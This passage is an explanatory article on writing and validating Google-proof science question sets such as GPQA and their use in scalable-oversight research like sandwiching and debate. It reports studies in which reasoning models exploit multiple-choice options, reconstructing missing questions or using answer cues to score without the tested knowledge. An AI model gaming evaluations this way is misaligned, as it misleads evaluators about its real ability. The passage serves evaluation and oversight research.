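# Writing and validating Google-proof graduate-level science question sets

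## What a Google-proof question set is and why one was built

A Google-proof question set is a collection of exam questions, usually in the natural sciences, that specialists can answer but able people from other fields mostly cannot, even when they can search the web. The best known is GPQA ("Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A"), which David Rein of New York University and seven co-authors released in 2023. Its questions cover biology, physics and chemistry, and each has four answer options. Researchers now use it as a standard test of the strongest AI models, but Rein's team also intended it for research on how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do. This account of GPQA is based on Rein's published explanation of the set and on later papers that describe or use it.

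A question is Google-proof if skilled people outside the field find it hard to answer even with unrestricted web search. The facts it depends on may all be online, as long as someone without training in the field would not know which ones to look for or how to use them. A useful question also needs an answer that specialists agree on, which the term "Google-proof" does not cover.

It is easy to write a question that specialists agree on, or one that stumps outsiders, if it only has to do one of the two. To take two invented examples, every chemist would give the same boiling point for ethanol at sea level, but so would anyone with a phone. If the question were instead to name the main product when a student heats a ketone with a strong base, outsiders couldn't find the answer by searching, but a chemist couldn't answer it either, because the writer left out which ketone.

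A question with both properties takes more work. In another invented example, a named compound goes through three reactions, and the question is how many separate hydrogen signals the product gives in an NMR spectrum, a standard readout of molecular structure. Textbooks cover every step, but an outsider would still have to recognise each reaction, apply them in order and judge the symmetry of a molecule that may have no web page of its own.

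Most of the easy ways to make a question harder also make it worse. Vague wording, a missing assumption or a wrong answer key will all lower outsiders' scores, so a flawed question can look exactly like a hard one if only outsiders are tested. Specialists' answers help to separate the two, but at this level they are also hard to interpret. Two people in the same subfield do not know all the same things, and a specialist who disagrees with the writer may have found a flaw or made a mistake.

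### The purpose: supervising work one cannot check

Scalable oversight is the study of how people can supervise AI on tasks they cannot check unaided. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wanted supervision that would stay reliable after models reach broadly human-level performance. Nobody had such a model to practise on in 2022, so they used "sandwiching", which the researcher Ajeya Cotra had proposed the year before. The experimenters pick a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. When the ordinary people believe they have succeeded, the experts mark the result.

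Medical advice is the standard example. A large language model has been trained on far more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a good deal of outdated and false material. If people with no medical training had a method for getting only sound advice from the model without asking a doctor, and doctors confirmed afterwards that the advice was sound, there would be some reason to trust the same method on problems where no doctor knows enough to check the answers.

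Someone must therefore know the answers to the questions, so that the experiment can be scored. The supervisors must not know them, or the experiment would measure their knowledge instead of the method. Since a real supervisor would have a web browser, questions that a quick search can answer are of limited use. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, lists GPQA among the datasets commonly used for this research and quotes its makers' hope that its difficulty "should enable realistic scalable oversight experiments".

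### Earlier ways of making the gap

Before GPQA, the same circle of researchers had created the gap artificially by limiting readers' time or access to the text. They started with *QuALITY* (Pang, Parrish and colleagues, 2021), a set of multiple-choice questions about English passages several thousand words long. They hired 22 writers, most of them with a background in literature or teaching, who wrote ten questions for each passage they read. Five annotators then tried each question, with 40 seconds to skim the passage or search it for keywords and 5 more to choose an answer. Another three to five annotators read the passage with no time limit. The writer earned a bonus if most of the hurried readers got a question wrong and the unhurried ones got it right. The finished set has 6,737 questions, including 3,360 that most of the hurried readers got wrong.

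Keyword search in a passage corresponds here to web search in GPQA, and reading the full passage corresponds to specialist training. The two sets are similar because Richard Yuanzhe Pang and Samuel Bowman worked on both.

Pang and colleagues were inspired by adversarial data collection, in which writers compose examples that a current AI model gets wrong, but they replaced the model with a person working under time pressure. Models of the time did so badly on long passages (the best reached 55.4%, against 93.5% for people) that fooling one would have taught a writer very little, and a set built around one model's weaknesses might be a poor test of others. Writers can also reason about what another person would find difficult. GPQA likewise had its writers try to stump people rather than a model.

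In QuALITY, agreement was lower on harder questions. Fresh readers with no time limit matched the key on 97.0% of the easier questions and 89.1% of the hard ones, and annotators were slightly less likely to rate a hard question as answerable and unambiguous. These questions were about stories and magazine articles that contained the evidence readers needed, so agreement was unlikely to be higher on graduate science questions.

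Bowman and colleagues ran their sandwiching experiment on QuALITY, with a five-minute limit, and on MMLU, a large collection of exam questions from high-school to professional level. On MMLU, people working alone and without web search scored 57%, the AI assistant scored 66% at best, and people using the assistant scored 75%. But the team had to drop one of its five participants on each task. Those two scored 84% and 89% unaided, better than the model, and seem to have been unusually good at trivia and speed-reading. The assumption that a non-specialist will not know the answer did not always hold.

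The participants who stayed in may also have known too much. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalyzed the data and found that on MMLU, people who talked with the assistant for more than one turn were less likely to be right. They suspect that participants simply gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's. A person and a model can outscore either one alone this way without the person noticing any of the model's errors, and the advantage shrinks as the model becomes able to answer the questions the person knew.

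The reanalysis is exploratory, but a new experiment by Recchia and colleagues is consistent with it. They gave 192 people two-option questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants initially got 55% right, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and 71% after questioning a model that scored 75% alone. In a second study, participants researched a model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones, which suggests that web access does not make non-experts competent judges.

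*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), on which Rein was a joint first author, tested judges who could not read the source text. Two debaters read a science-fiction story and argued for opposite answers to a QuALITY question, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Because the stories were hidden and fictional, judges had almost no prior knowledge to use, and in 91% of debates their opening estimate lay between 45% and 55%. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of debates, compared with 74% when they heard from a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time.

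The experiment is clean, but Michael and colleagues themselves call it a "limited notion of expertise gap". The debaters' advantage was access to a document, so anyone could have caught up with them by reading it. A layperson could not catch up with a quantum physicist so easily. Michael and colleagues also expected the experiment to be hard to extend to other subjects, because it would need a steady supply of questions unfamiliar to the judges. GPQA offered such a supply, with an expertise gap that comes from years of training.

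### The GPQA process in outline

A specialist, called the writer, composed each question, its four options and an explanation of the answer. The option that the writer marked as correct became the answer key, and the other three were distractors, wrong answers meant to look plausible. An expert validator, a second specialist in the same field, then answered the question without knowing the key and commented on it. The writer could then revise the question once. Another expert validator answered it after that, but there was no second revision, so a fault found only at this stage could remain.

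Next, three non-expert validators attempted the question. Each held or was pursuing a PhD in another field, so they were used to hard technical material and to looking things up. They had unrestricted web access and spent more than half an hour on a question on average. Unlike QuALITY's readers, who failed because they were rushed, these validators had time but lacked the background.

Finally, the team filtered the GPQA questions into three nested sets: an extended set of all 546 questions collected, a main set of 448, and a Diamond set of 198, for which it required the strongest evidence of expert agreement.

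Across the extended set, expert validators matched the answer key 65% of the time, or 74% after a correction for slips they acknowledged. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) puts the non-expert validators' score at 34%. Blind guessing among four options gives 25%, so half an hour with the web helped the non-experts very little. A non-expert who solved about one question in eight and guessed at the rest would score 34% (0.12 + 0.88 × 0.25 = 0.34). This is only one way to interpret the score, since the actual validators will have ruled out some distractors and been misled by others.

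The expert results are weaker, because even after correction about a quarter of expert answers disagree with the answer key, far more than on the hard half of QuALITY. Some of those answers will be mistakes on good questions and others will reflect flawed questions, but the percentage doesn't show how many are of each kind. The 40-point gap between experts and outsiders is still large, and an oversight experiment needs such a gap.

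It also needs a model that scores within that gap. According to Zollicoffer and colleagues, GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, scored 39% at the time of GPQA's release, a little above the outsiders and well below the specialists. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, list graduate-level science among the tasks at which models now succeed. When they looked for material for their own oversight experiment, they found most available benchmarks either saturated, with scores too near the top to tell models apart, or noisily labelled, and they chose programming problems and abstract grid puzzles.

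Two later question sets are useful comparisons because their builders tested difficulty in other ways. For *Humanity's Last Exam* (HLE), Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gathered 2,500 questions in over a hundred subjects from nearly 1,000 contributors, and required that a quick internet search not yield the answers. They kept only questions that current AI models answered wrongly, a method called model screening, and sent those questions to human experts for review.

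*SuperGPQA* (2025) is a much larger set, with 26,529 questions in 285 graduate disciplines, which annotators adapted from textbooks, websites and other existing sources. Its builders used AI models to flag suspicious or overly easy questions, then had experts with web access recheck the suspicious ones. As in GPQA, they defined experts as people who had or were pursuing a PhD.

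## Recruiting specialists and writing the questions

Later projects have mostly stayed close to GPQA's definition of an expert as someone who has a PhD or is working on one. For *SciPredict*, Sehwag, Lau and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists to write questions about the outcomes of recent experiments. Of these specialists, 54.5% had a doctorate, 34.3% a master's degree and 11.2% a bachelor's. Degrees are easy to check but are weak evidence that someone can write a good question.

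Recruitment limits quality because most people with the deepest expertise already have good jobs and aren't looking for extra income. Good pay helps, but a project still depends on people who find the work interesting or want to contribute to AI evaluation. It also needs at least two specialists in each field, because someone other than the writer has to check each question.

It can be hard to find a second specialist who is able to check a question. For *SFBench*, Costello, Mayfield and colleagues (2026) recruited ten materials scientists to write claims such as "this alloy superconducts at this temperature" and rate how feasible each one was. They chose four subfields, partly based on which specialists were available, and found at least two people for each. Even so, the writers kept to their own narrow specialities, and a colleague from the same subfield often knew too little to judge their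 claims. The team had to ask for claims that another expert in the subfield could reasonably assess. This limits how difficult a question can be, since someone other than its writer must be able to check it.

Expert time is the other constraint. GPQA's writers spent roughly half an hour on each question. Sehwag's team needed 7,380 expert hours and $336,000 for 405 questions, or about 18 hours and $830 each, including review. Their writers had to read a new paper, describe the experiment without revealing the result, and collect the background knowledge needed to predict it.

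### What a writer has to deliver

A writer's first task is to write a question with one objective answer, meaning that another specialist would reach the same answer from the question and existing knowledge in the field. An answer can be true and still not meet this standard. In SciPredict, the right answer is whatever the experiment found, but a separate group of specialists predicted only about 20% of the outcomes correctly. Their accuracy was about 80% on the outcomes they considered most predictable without running the experiment, and about 5% on those they considered least predictable. Most SciPredict questions would fail as GPQA questions because the specialists would not agree with the answer key.

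Writers also have to state the assumptions they make without noticing. Costello and colleagues found that phrases such as "low temperature" and "high pressure" caused trouble, and asked for exact values instead. A low temperature may mean a few degrees above absolute zero to a superconductor researcher, but a cold winter's day to a battery engineer. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) similarly required each question in *FrontierScience*, a set of science problems from OpenAI, to supply every variable, unit and piece of information used in the final answer.

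The SFBench writers first attended joint training sessions, where they wrote practice claims, ran them through a baseline language model and varied the wording and difficulty to see what the model could handle. They then worked without discussing their claims with one another, so that a colleague could judge each claim independently. The team also tried giving them claims drafted by a language model as starting points, but the writers found these hard to evaluate and were slowed down by them. Matching the drafts to a technical biography of each writer helped, but fewer than 10% of the finished claims began this way.

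The writer's explanation of the answer lets a second specialist see where the two lines of reasoning differ. Without it, a specialist who gets a different answer can only report the disagreement. The FrontierScience writers supplied a full solution to each problem and named the sources that inspired it. The SFBench writers could cite only publicly available literature and data.

Mistakes that people actually make are a good source of distractors. *SuperGPQA*'s instructions for calculation problems suggest wrong answers that come from a rounding error, a reversed sign or a misplaced digit.

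Careless distractors can give the answer away. *FormationEval, an open multiple-choice benchmark for petroleum geoscience* (2026) reports that in its first version the right answer was the longest option in over 55% of questions, where chance would give 25%. The word "always" appeared 49 times, only in wrong answers, and "may" appeared 13 times, only in right ones. A revision replaced every "always", added "may" to some distractors and lengthened 136 distractors, after which the right answer was the longest option in 43.2% of questions. Picking the longest option would now fail more often than it succeeds, as the paper points out, but a test-taker who knew no geology could still use it to score 18 points above chance.

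### Making a question resist search

A question resists search when no page states its answer, when reaching the answer takes several steps, and when the facts come from subfields that an outsider would not think to connect. The example below is invented, although the biology in it is standard. Suppose that a molecular biologist starts with this draft:

> Which DNA sequence does the enzyme TaqI cut? (a) TCGA (b) GATC (c) CCGG (d) AGCT

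DNA is a chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T, and TaqI cuts it wherever the sequence TCGA occurs. Anyone can find this in seconds, so the writer makes up a piece of DNA and asks about that:

> A piece of DNA contains the pair CG in exactly four places, which read TCGA, CCGA, TCGG and TCGG on the top strand. Into how many pieces does TaqI cut it?

No page states this answer, but the question is barely harder, because an outsider can look up the site TaqI cuts, find the one TCGA in the sequence and answer "two". The change also makes the question ambiguous. A single cut leaves circular DNA in one piece, so the writer has to add that the DNA is linear.

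The next change adds a step from another subfield. Before using TaqI, a student treats the DNA with bisulfite and then uses PCR, the usual method for making many copies of a stretch of DNA. Bisulfite alters each C so that PCR copies it as a T, unless the C carries a methyl group, a small chemical tag that cells often attach to a C followed by a G. An outsider must now realise that the treatment changes where TaqI can cut, since it can turn CCGA into TCGA, for instance.

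But the answer now depends on which Cs carry methyl groups. If none do, every C becomes a T, so TaqI has nowhere to cut and the DNA stays whole. The writer therefore states that the C in every CG carries a methyl group and that no other C does.

A second problem is easier to miss. The two strands of DNA normally mirror each other, but after bisulfite treatment they no longer match, and PCR can copy either one. The number of pieces depends on which:

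| Site on the original top strand | Untreated DNA | Copy of treated top strand | Copy of treated bottom strand |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCGA | cut | cut | cut |
| CCGA | no cut | cut | no cut |
| TCGG | no cut | no cut | cut |
| TCGG | no cut | no cut | cut |
| **Pieces** | **2** | **3** | **4** |

A writer who always works with the top strand might never think to mention it, and a colleague who followed the bottom strand would answer "four" with good reason. With that repaired, the question reads:

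> A linear piece of DNA contains the pair CG in exactly four places, which read TCGA, CCGA, TCGG and TCGG on the top strand. The C in every CG carries a methyl group, and no other C does. A student treats the DNA with bisulfite until the reaction is complete, uses PCR to copy the whole of the treated top strand, and digests the product fully with TaqI. How many pieces result? (a) 1 (b) 2 (c) 3 (d) 4

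The answer is three, and each distractor matches a particular mistake. Someone who forgets that methyl groups protect a C will answer "one", someone who ignores the bisulfite will answer "two", and someone who follows the wrong strand will answer "four".

Each repair also gives outsiders some help. The words "treated top strand" are a hint that the strands differ, but without them the question has two defensible answers, so the writer has to keep them. The writer also can't be sure that the final version is Google-proof, because laboratories routinely combine bisulfite with cutting enzymes and protocols are online. A patient chemist might work out the answer in half an hour, and the only way to find out is to have some chemists try the question.

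The SFBench writers used a more general method. They took a familiar alloy, raised the share of one element past the point where the metal's structure changes and it becomes brittle, and then claimed that someone had used the new alloy for a job that requires a metal that bends. There was usually no literature on the new alloy, so readers had to work out its properties, but the experts' ratings still agreed strongly. However, this method produces only false claims. Costello and colleagues report that new feasible claims tended to be either obviously feasible or impossible to settle without an experiment. Writers of Google-proof questions likewise need new cases that aren't obvious but can be resolved with established science.

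### Adapting old problems or commissioning new ones

Writing questions from scratch is slow, and *SuperGPQA* instead adapts existing problems. Experts picked the sources, and undergraduates and master's students from leading Chinese universities rewrote the problems as multiple-choice questions, adding distractors to give each one four to ten options. AI models drafted some of the distractors.

At first the students also chose the sources. The experts kept judging the resulting questions too easy or unreliable, and the builders say they wasted a significant portion of their early funding, though they don't give an amount. After that, only experts could choose sources, and they had to attach a screenshot of the original, which made later checking much faster.

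Some annotators, including experts, also treated solutions posted on exercise websites as confirmation of their own answers. Some of those solutions were wrong, including ones the sites described as verified, and correcting the errors took a lot of time and money. The builders noticed that several leading AI models gave the same wrong answers with the same faulty working, which suggests the models had learned them from those sites. The final instructions ranked textbook examples with worked solutions first and problems that came with only an answer last.

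Calculation and reasoning problems that the students converted to multiple choice usually separated strong from weak models better than questions originally written as multiple choice. Questions asking "which of these statements is correct?" caused the most trouble because it was easy to add a "wrong" statement that was actually true, and neither the students nor the AI models were good at spotting this.

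This method gave the builders more breadth than GPQA's makers could have paid for. The drawback is that most questions already have a worked solution somewhere, and anyone who finds it, or any model trained on it, has the answer.

Wang and colleagues returned to original problems and recruited a different kind of writer. For the olympiad track, they worked with 42 former medallists or national team coaches from international science olympiads, who had won 108 medals between them. For the research track, they asked 45 scientists, from doctoral candidates to professors, for tasks that might come up in a research project and would take a researcher at least three to five hours. Writers could start from a known idea but had to recombine or alter it to make the task new.

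They then discarded or reworked problems that OpenAI's internal models solved, and warn that this probably biases the set against OpenAI's models compared with others. They published 100 of more than 500 olympiad problems and 60 of more than 200 research problems, and kept the rest private to help detect leaks. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, the best model they tested, scored 77% on the olympiad problems and 25% on the research problems.

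The writers have better credentials than GPQA's, and the research tasks are closer to real scientific work. But no outsiders tried to solve the problems, so the argument that they resist search depends on their being new, and novelty was not enough in the DNA example. Having outsiders try them would be expensive if each attempt took an afternoon.

### Multiple choice or a short exact answer

The answer to each FrontierScience olympiad problem is a number or an algebraic expression in physics and chemistry, and a short phrase in biology. This format, which gives no options to choose from, almost rules out lucky guesses but restricts what writers can ask about. The set leans towards physics and chemistry because it is harder to write biology problems with easily verified answers. The research tasks need longer answers, which an AI model marks against a ten-point rubric, and seven points counts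 as success. Wang and colleagues expect more noise in those scores.

Multiple-choice questions are easy to mark exactly, but they allow lucky guesses and, more seriously, their options give solvers information about the answer. After making a careless mistake in the calculation for a quantum computing question, one of GPQA's expert validators remarked that a solver could have found the answer by checking which options met two general mathematical conditions.

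The most direct measurement on GPQA comes from Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They gave models the Diamond questions without the options and used a second model to judge whether each reply meant the same as the answer key. Accuracy fell by more than 20%, and the best models scored 60%. Blind guessing cannot explain the whole drop, because a model that knew 60% of the answers and guessed at the rest would score 70% with four options, and these models had scored higher than that with the options.

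Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, kept the options but made elimination harder. They took five GPQA questions on the same topic, put all twenty options in one list and had the model match each question to its answer. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash dropped from 88.7% to 81.2%, and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, from 65.5% to 50.8%. The models had to answer with little or no reasoning beforehand, so these scores are lower than usual. Middling models lost up to 15 points, while Gemma 3 12B, which was already near chance, lost about one. These uneven drops make it hard to believe the FormationEval paper's argument that leftover cues in the options don't matter for comparing models because they help every model equally.

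Reasoning models seem especially good at using the answer options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, including GPQA Diamond. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher when they saw the options before reasoning than when they had to answer without them. That figure pools many kinds of question, including school mathematics, so it is not an estimate for GPQA. When models saw the options only after reasoning, their multiple-choice scores remained a fair guide to how well they could answer without options.

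A stricter test is to show a model only the answer options, without the question. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right answer this way, and it scored 34% on *SuperGPQA*, where they put chance at 10%. They say GPQA's creators took explicit measures against such shortcuts, and they suspect that distractors written by AI models make the problem worse.

When a model picks the right answer without seeing the question, it is sometimes using knowledge of the subject, though not the knowledge the writer wanted to test. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read the models' written reasoning and found that they often worked out the missing question and then answered it. On a set of school science questions, when a model guessed at the question and got the answer right, its guess matched the real question 83%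 of the time. Other successes came from flaws that a writer can fix. In one question about heat, the right answer was the only option that wasn't a kitchen item. When the researchers replaced it with a gas stove, the model could no longer find the right answer.

Deleting the questions that a model can guess from the options alone is a less reliable fix. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026), a study of legal questions, reports that after this kind of filtering, the filtering model scored 20.4% on the remaining questions with the question text hidden, while OpenAI's GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The problem disappeared only where the options were bare references to statements in the question, such as "i and iii". Some *SuperGPQA* questions use the same format, which should prevent models from solving them from the options alone.

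The order of the answer options also affects scores. The Diamond file stores the correct answer first, so anyone who runs the test has to shuffle the options. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) reports that changing the order of the options or the position of the right answer usually changed models' Diamond scores by more than five points, and that models did best when the right answer always came first. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports that people using an interface that didn't shuffle the options chose the first one 38.2% of the time, against 20.9% on other question sets, and treats the difference as a bias towards the first position. But the first option was always correct, so 38.2% is also their score, and it is close to the 34% that GPQA's non-expert validators achieved. These figures can't be used to tell who noticed the pattern and who knew the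 answer.

GPQA had little alternative to multiple choice in 2023. Chandak and colleagues found that models have only recently become good enough at judging whether two answers match. Options are also useful in oversight research, because debate experiments need a wrong answer that is plausible enough to defend. For a new set, Raman and colleagues recommend writing each question so that it makes sense without its options and has one standard answer. The DNA question above would meet both conditions, and its writer could still add options for the experiments that need them. Making a question work without options is harder once it has been written. When two of Chandak's team reviewed the 198 Diamond questions, they agreed on only 126 as specific enough to answer without the options and as having a single right answer.

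## Expert validation and revision

GPQA's expert validators answered each question before seeing the answer key or the writer's explanation, then saw both and wrote comments. The writer could revise the question once using the first expert's comments, and a second expert checked the result in the same way. Each check took roughly 15 minutes.

Suppose the writer of the invented DNA question from the previous section submits it without saying which strand of the treated DNA the student copies. The writer's answer is three pieces. The first expert follows the bottom strand and answers "four", then reads the explanation, realises that the writer followed the top strand, and comments that the question allows either. The writer adds the words "treated top strand". The second expert, who doesn't know about the disagreement, answers "three", and only this second answer tests the wording that later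 test-takers will see.

### Answering before seeing the key

An expert who answers blind can expose a flaw without noticing it, as the first expert did in the DNA example by following the other strand. An expert who starts with the writer's explanation has to look for the flaw deliberately, and the explanation makes it harder to find because it begins with the top strand and every step after that is correct.

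Anchoring is the pull towards an answer one has already seen. *Legal Guidance in the Wild* (2026), a study of people asking chatbots for legal help, had two reviewers check pre-filled labels on 200 conversations instead of labelling them from scratch. They marked the topic label as correct in 94% of their judgments. The study acknowledges that this procedure may have caused anchoring, but no second group labelled the same conversations without seeing the pre-filled labels, so the size of the effect is unknown.

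Having validators answer blind also exposes careless checking. Someone who guesses on four-option questions matches the key only 25% of the time, whereas a reviewer who simply approves every question agrees with the writer every time.

*AgentVidBench* (2026) reports what blind answering caught in a set of 100 questions about videos. Its five authors wrote the questions, each with 26 options and an explanation of the answer. For each question, two authors who hadn't written it worked out the answer without seeing the key. They flagged 22 questions, mostly because one of them had picked a different option or found the wording ambiguous. The authors corrected seven keys, replaced one question and clarified the wording of 23. With 26 options, a guess matches the key less than 4% of the time, so a match is better evidence that the key is right than a match on GPQA. Disagreements about a video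 are also easier to settle than disagreements about graduate chemistry, since everyone can watch the video again.

The drawback is that the expert has to solve the problem. This is manageable when it takes 15 minutes, but not when it takes half a day, as with the research tasks in FrontierScience. Wang and colleagues instead had reviewers read each problem together with its answer and solution. If a reviewer and the writer disagreed, they either reached a consensus or discarded the problem. Olympiad problems went through at least one such review and research tasks at least two, and then experts did a final check of the whole set.

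*ACADREASON* (2025), a set of 50 research questions from OPPO's AI Agent Team, also relies on inspection. Three experts judged whether each question had clear boundaries, contained all the necessary information and followed the logic of its field. The questions come from recent theory papers, and a full answer covers a paper's main contributions, so an expert answering without seeing the paper would have to redo much of its work.

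Inspection of this kind can find vague wording and missing information, but it gives much weaker evidence that a specialist would reach the keyed answer unaided. A consensus rule also hides how much the experts disagreed, because it keeps only problems on which two people agree. GPQA could report a rate of disagreement because its extended set includes the questions on which experts and writers disagreed.

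### From 65% to 74%

The experts' 65% agreement with the key on the extended set became 74% after the GPQA team read all their responses. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert had admitted to a mistake or described how it happened. Counting those cases as agreement gives

65% + (0.25 × 35%) = 73.75%, or about 74%.

The corrected figure of 74% depends on what experts wrote after seeing the answer key. Some will have made a mistake without saying so, which makes the figure too low, and others may have accepted a confident explanation that was itself wrong, which makes it too high.

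The remaining 26% is an upper estimate of the share of flawed questions in the extended set. It counts every unexplained mismatch as a flawed question, although some experts must have answered good questions wrongly without realising why. If the 65% includes first-round answers, some of the mismatches will also come from faults that the writer later fixed.

The true share of flawed questions could be higher than 26%, because experts can match the key of a flawed question. By guessing, they would do so a quarter of the time. At that rate, the true share is below 26% only if experts miss more than about 9% of the sound questions without admitting a mistake, which seems likely on questions this hard. If they miss 15% this way, about 18% of the questions are flawed.

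The rate at which experts disagree with an answer key can overstate how many of its answers are wrong. For *MuseBench* (2026), a set of questions about audiovisual arts, two experts answered 320 questions without seeing the key and disagreed with it on 13.4% and 15.6% of them. A third expert reviewed the disagreements against the original clips, which led to changes to 17 of the key's answers (5.3%) and to the wording of 13 questions.

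The same proportion may not hold for GPQA. Half of the questions in the *MuseBench* sample have several right answers, which gives experts more ways to miss part of the key. The third expert also looked only at disagreements, so a wrong key that both experts had matched would have stayed in.

### A fault with no revision round left

After GPQA's release, a question about noise in quantum computing drew criticism on Twitter. A quantum state describes the condition of a system such as a qubit, the basic unit of a quantum computer. A quantum channel describes how that state changes, for example through noise, and Kraus operators are a set of matrices that specify the channel's effect. The question asked for the state of a qubit after a standard kind of noise called depolarizing, but it wrongly referred to the Kraus operators "of the given state", when only channels have Kraus operators.

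The first expert made a careless mistake, accepted the key and said they "liked the question a lot", without mentioning the wording. The second expert spotted the faulty wording and supplied corrected versions of both phrases, with references. But the writer's only revision came before the second expert's check, so the question went out uncorrected.

GPQA's creators believe that the question also gives one of the operators the wrong coefficient. A physicist who contacted them after the release could still tell that the intended option was correct from general properties the answer must have.

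It is debatable whether the wording makes this a flawed question. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had physicists review six sets of physics problems. A missing assumption counted as a fault in the question only if a solver needed it to determine the answer and couldn't infer it unambiguously from the text. A quantum physicist can probably infer that "state" should say "channel", so a similar standard would excuse the wording. A wrong coefficient is more serious, because a solver who trusts it and calculates carefully could get an answer that isn't among the options.

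The case also shows how little the agreement rate records. The correction from 65% to 74% counts slips like the first expert's as agreement, so this slip counts in favour of a question whose text contained at least one error. The second expert's comment was more informative than either expert's answer.

A second revision would have fixed the phrasing quickly, but nobody would have tested the new text. Even a small edit can change a question, as the word "linear" did in the DNA example. *PHYRD* (2026), a set of theoretical physics problems, has a stricter process in which a solver who sees only the problem statement attempts it, and reviewers compare the attempt with the reference solution. If they then change the statement, someone has to solve it blind again. If they change only the solution or the marking criteria, they review the existing attempt again. They also check digital fingerprints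 of the files to confirm that the final version is the one they reviewed.

Under this rule, GPQA would have needed a third expert for every question the second expert wanted to change, and sometimes a fourth. A compromise that would need fewer reviews is to let writers make corrections that clearly cannot affect the answer, such as replacing "state" with "channel", and to send all other changes to another expert. Someone would still have to decide which corrections cannot affect the answer.

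### What two matching answers prove

When two experts match the key, the question is probably sound, but the probability depends on how often experts match the key on flawed questions. Suppose that 75% of questions are sound, and that an expert matches the key on 85% of sound questions and 25% of flawed ones. These rates are assumptions chosen to roughly match GPQA's results.

If 750 of 1,000 questions are sound, and each expert independently matches the answer key on 85% of the sound questions and 25% of the flawed ones, two experts will both match it on about 542 sound questions and 16 flawed ones. A question with two matches therefore has a 97% chance of being sound (542 of 558), compared with 91% after a single match and 75% before any validation.

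The 25% figure is the weak point because it assumes that experts match a flawed key only as often as they would by guessing. Experts in a field attend similar courses and read the same textbooks, so they may share the misconception that led the writer to the wrong key. They may also share a habit that hides an ambiguity. If most molecular biologists followed the top strand by default, both experts would answer "three" to the first draft of the DNA question, and neither would notice the missing information.

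If experts match flawed keys 60% of the time, about 90 of the 250 flawed questions, rather than 16, would get two matches, and the chance that a question with two matches is sound would fall to 86%. The table lists the chance for each possible result.

| Expert answers that match the key | If experts match flawed keys 25% of the time | If experts match flawed keys 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 97% | 86% |
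| One | 67% | 61% |
| Neither | 11% | 30% |

Even a low average can be misleading, because some flaws are much easier to overlook than others. Suppose experts always match a quarter of the flawed questions, perhaps because of a common misconception, and never match the rest. The average is still 25%, but about 62 flawed questions now get two matches instead of 16, and a question with two matches has a 90% chance of being sound. Two experts are good at removing questions that specialists find confusing, but they can't remove a question whose error looks right to specialists.

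Adding more experts doesn't solve this problem either, because it averages out individual slips but helps much less when the experts have all learned the same mistake. For *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of questions about chemical reasoning, eight chemists answered a sample of 600 questions before seeing the evidence from the source papers. At least five of the eight chose the labelled answer on 94% of the questions. With the rates assumed above, 98% of sound questions would pass this test. Only 3% of flawed questions would pass if each expert matched the flawed key 25% of the time, but 59% would pass if each matched it 60% of the time.

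GPQA guesses that experts rarely match the answer key for the wrong reasons, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. The only method it identifies for doing so is to have the writer and validators meet and compare how each understood the question. A cheaper version would be to have validators write down their reasoning before they see the key, then compare it with the writer's explanation later.

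The calculation also assumes that both experts answered the same question, which isn't true if the writer revised it in between. When a revision affects the answer, the first expert's match is weak evidence about the final version, and the 91% for a single match is a better estimate than 97%.

The same method can roughly estimate how weak inspection is as evidence. Suppose a reviewer who has seen the key approves 95% of sound questions and 60% of flawed ones. One approval then raises the chance that a question is sound from 75% to 83%, while one blind match at the original rates raises it to 91%. The 60% is a guess, but it would have to be much lower for an approval to be as strong evidence as a match.

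### Reviewing a question in three to five minutes

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) had far more questions to check than GPQA. About 13,000 submissions got past the AI models and reached human reviewers. If two experts had spent 15 minutes answering each one, as on GPQA, the work would have taken 6,500 hours, compared with about 270 hours for GPQA's 546 questions. Phan and colleagues estimated that an HLE review would take three to five minutes on average.

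The reviewers had graduate degrees and chose submissions in their own fields. In the first round, each question received one to three reviews, mainly to help the contributor improve it. Reviewers wrote feedback and scored the question from 0 (discard) to 5 ("top-notch and perfect"). For the second round, the organisers selected reviewers whose earlier feedback had been especially thorough. These reviewers read the first-round comments and scored the questions again, from 0 to 6, and the organisers approved the best.

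Reviewers saw the proposed answer and were supposed to check that it was plausible. They did not have to verify the solution if doing so would take more than five minutes or they lacked the background. For many of the hardest questions, the writer may therefore have been the only person who worked through the answer before release.

The scoring rubric would not have made up for this. The first-round scores mostly reflect how difficult a question is and how much revision it needs, so a hard, well-written question with a wrong answer key could earn a 5. Reviewers who doubted the answer could choose "Unsure" instead of a score, but they had to suspect an error first. Several AI models had also already failed the questions, and a model's correct answer is marked wrong when the key is wrong.

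Phan and colleagues did part of the checking after releasing HLE. They invited the public to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full. This is a reasonable way to handle so many questions, but it meant people were using the set to compare models while the checking continued. Ansari and colleagues later reviewed HLE's 202 text-only physics questions and kept 116.

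### Settling disagreements

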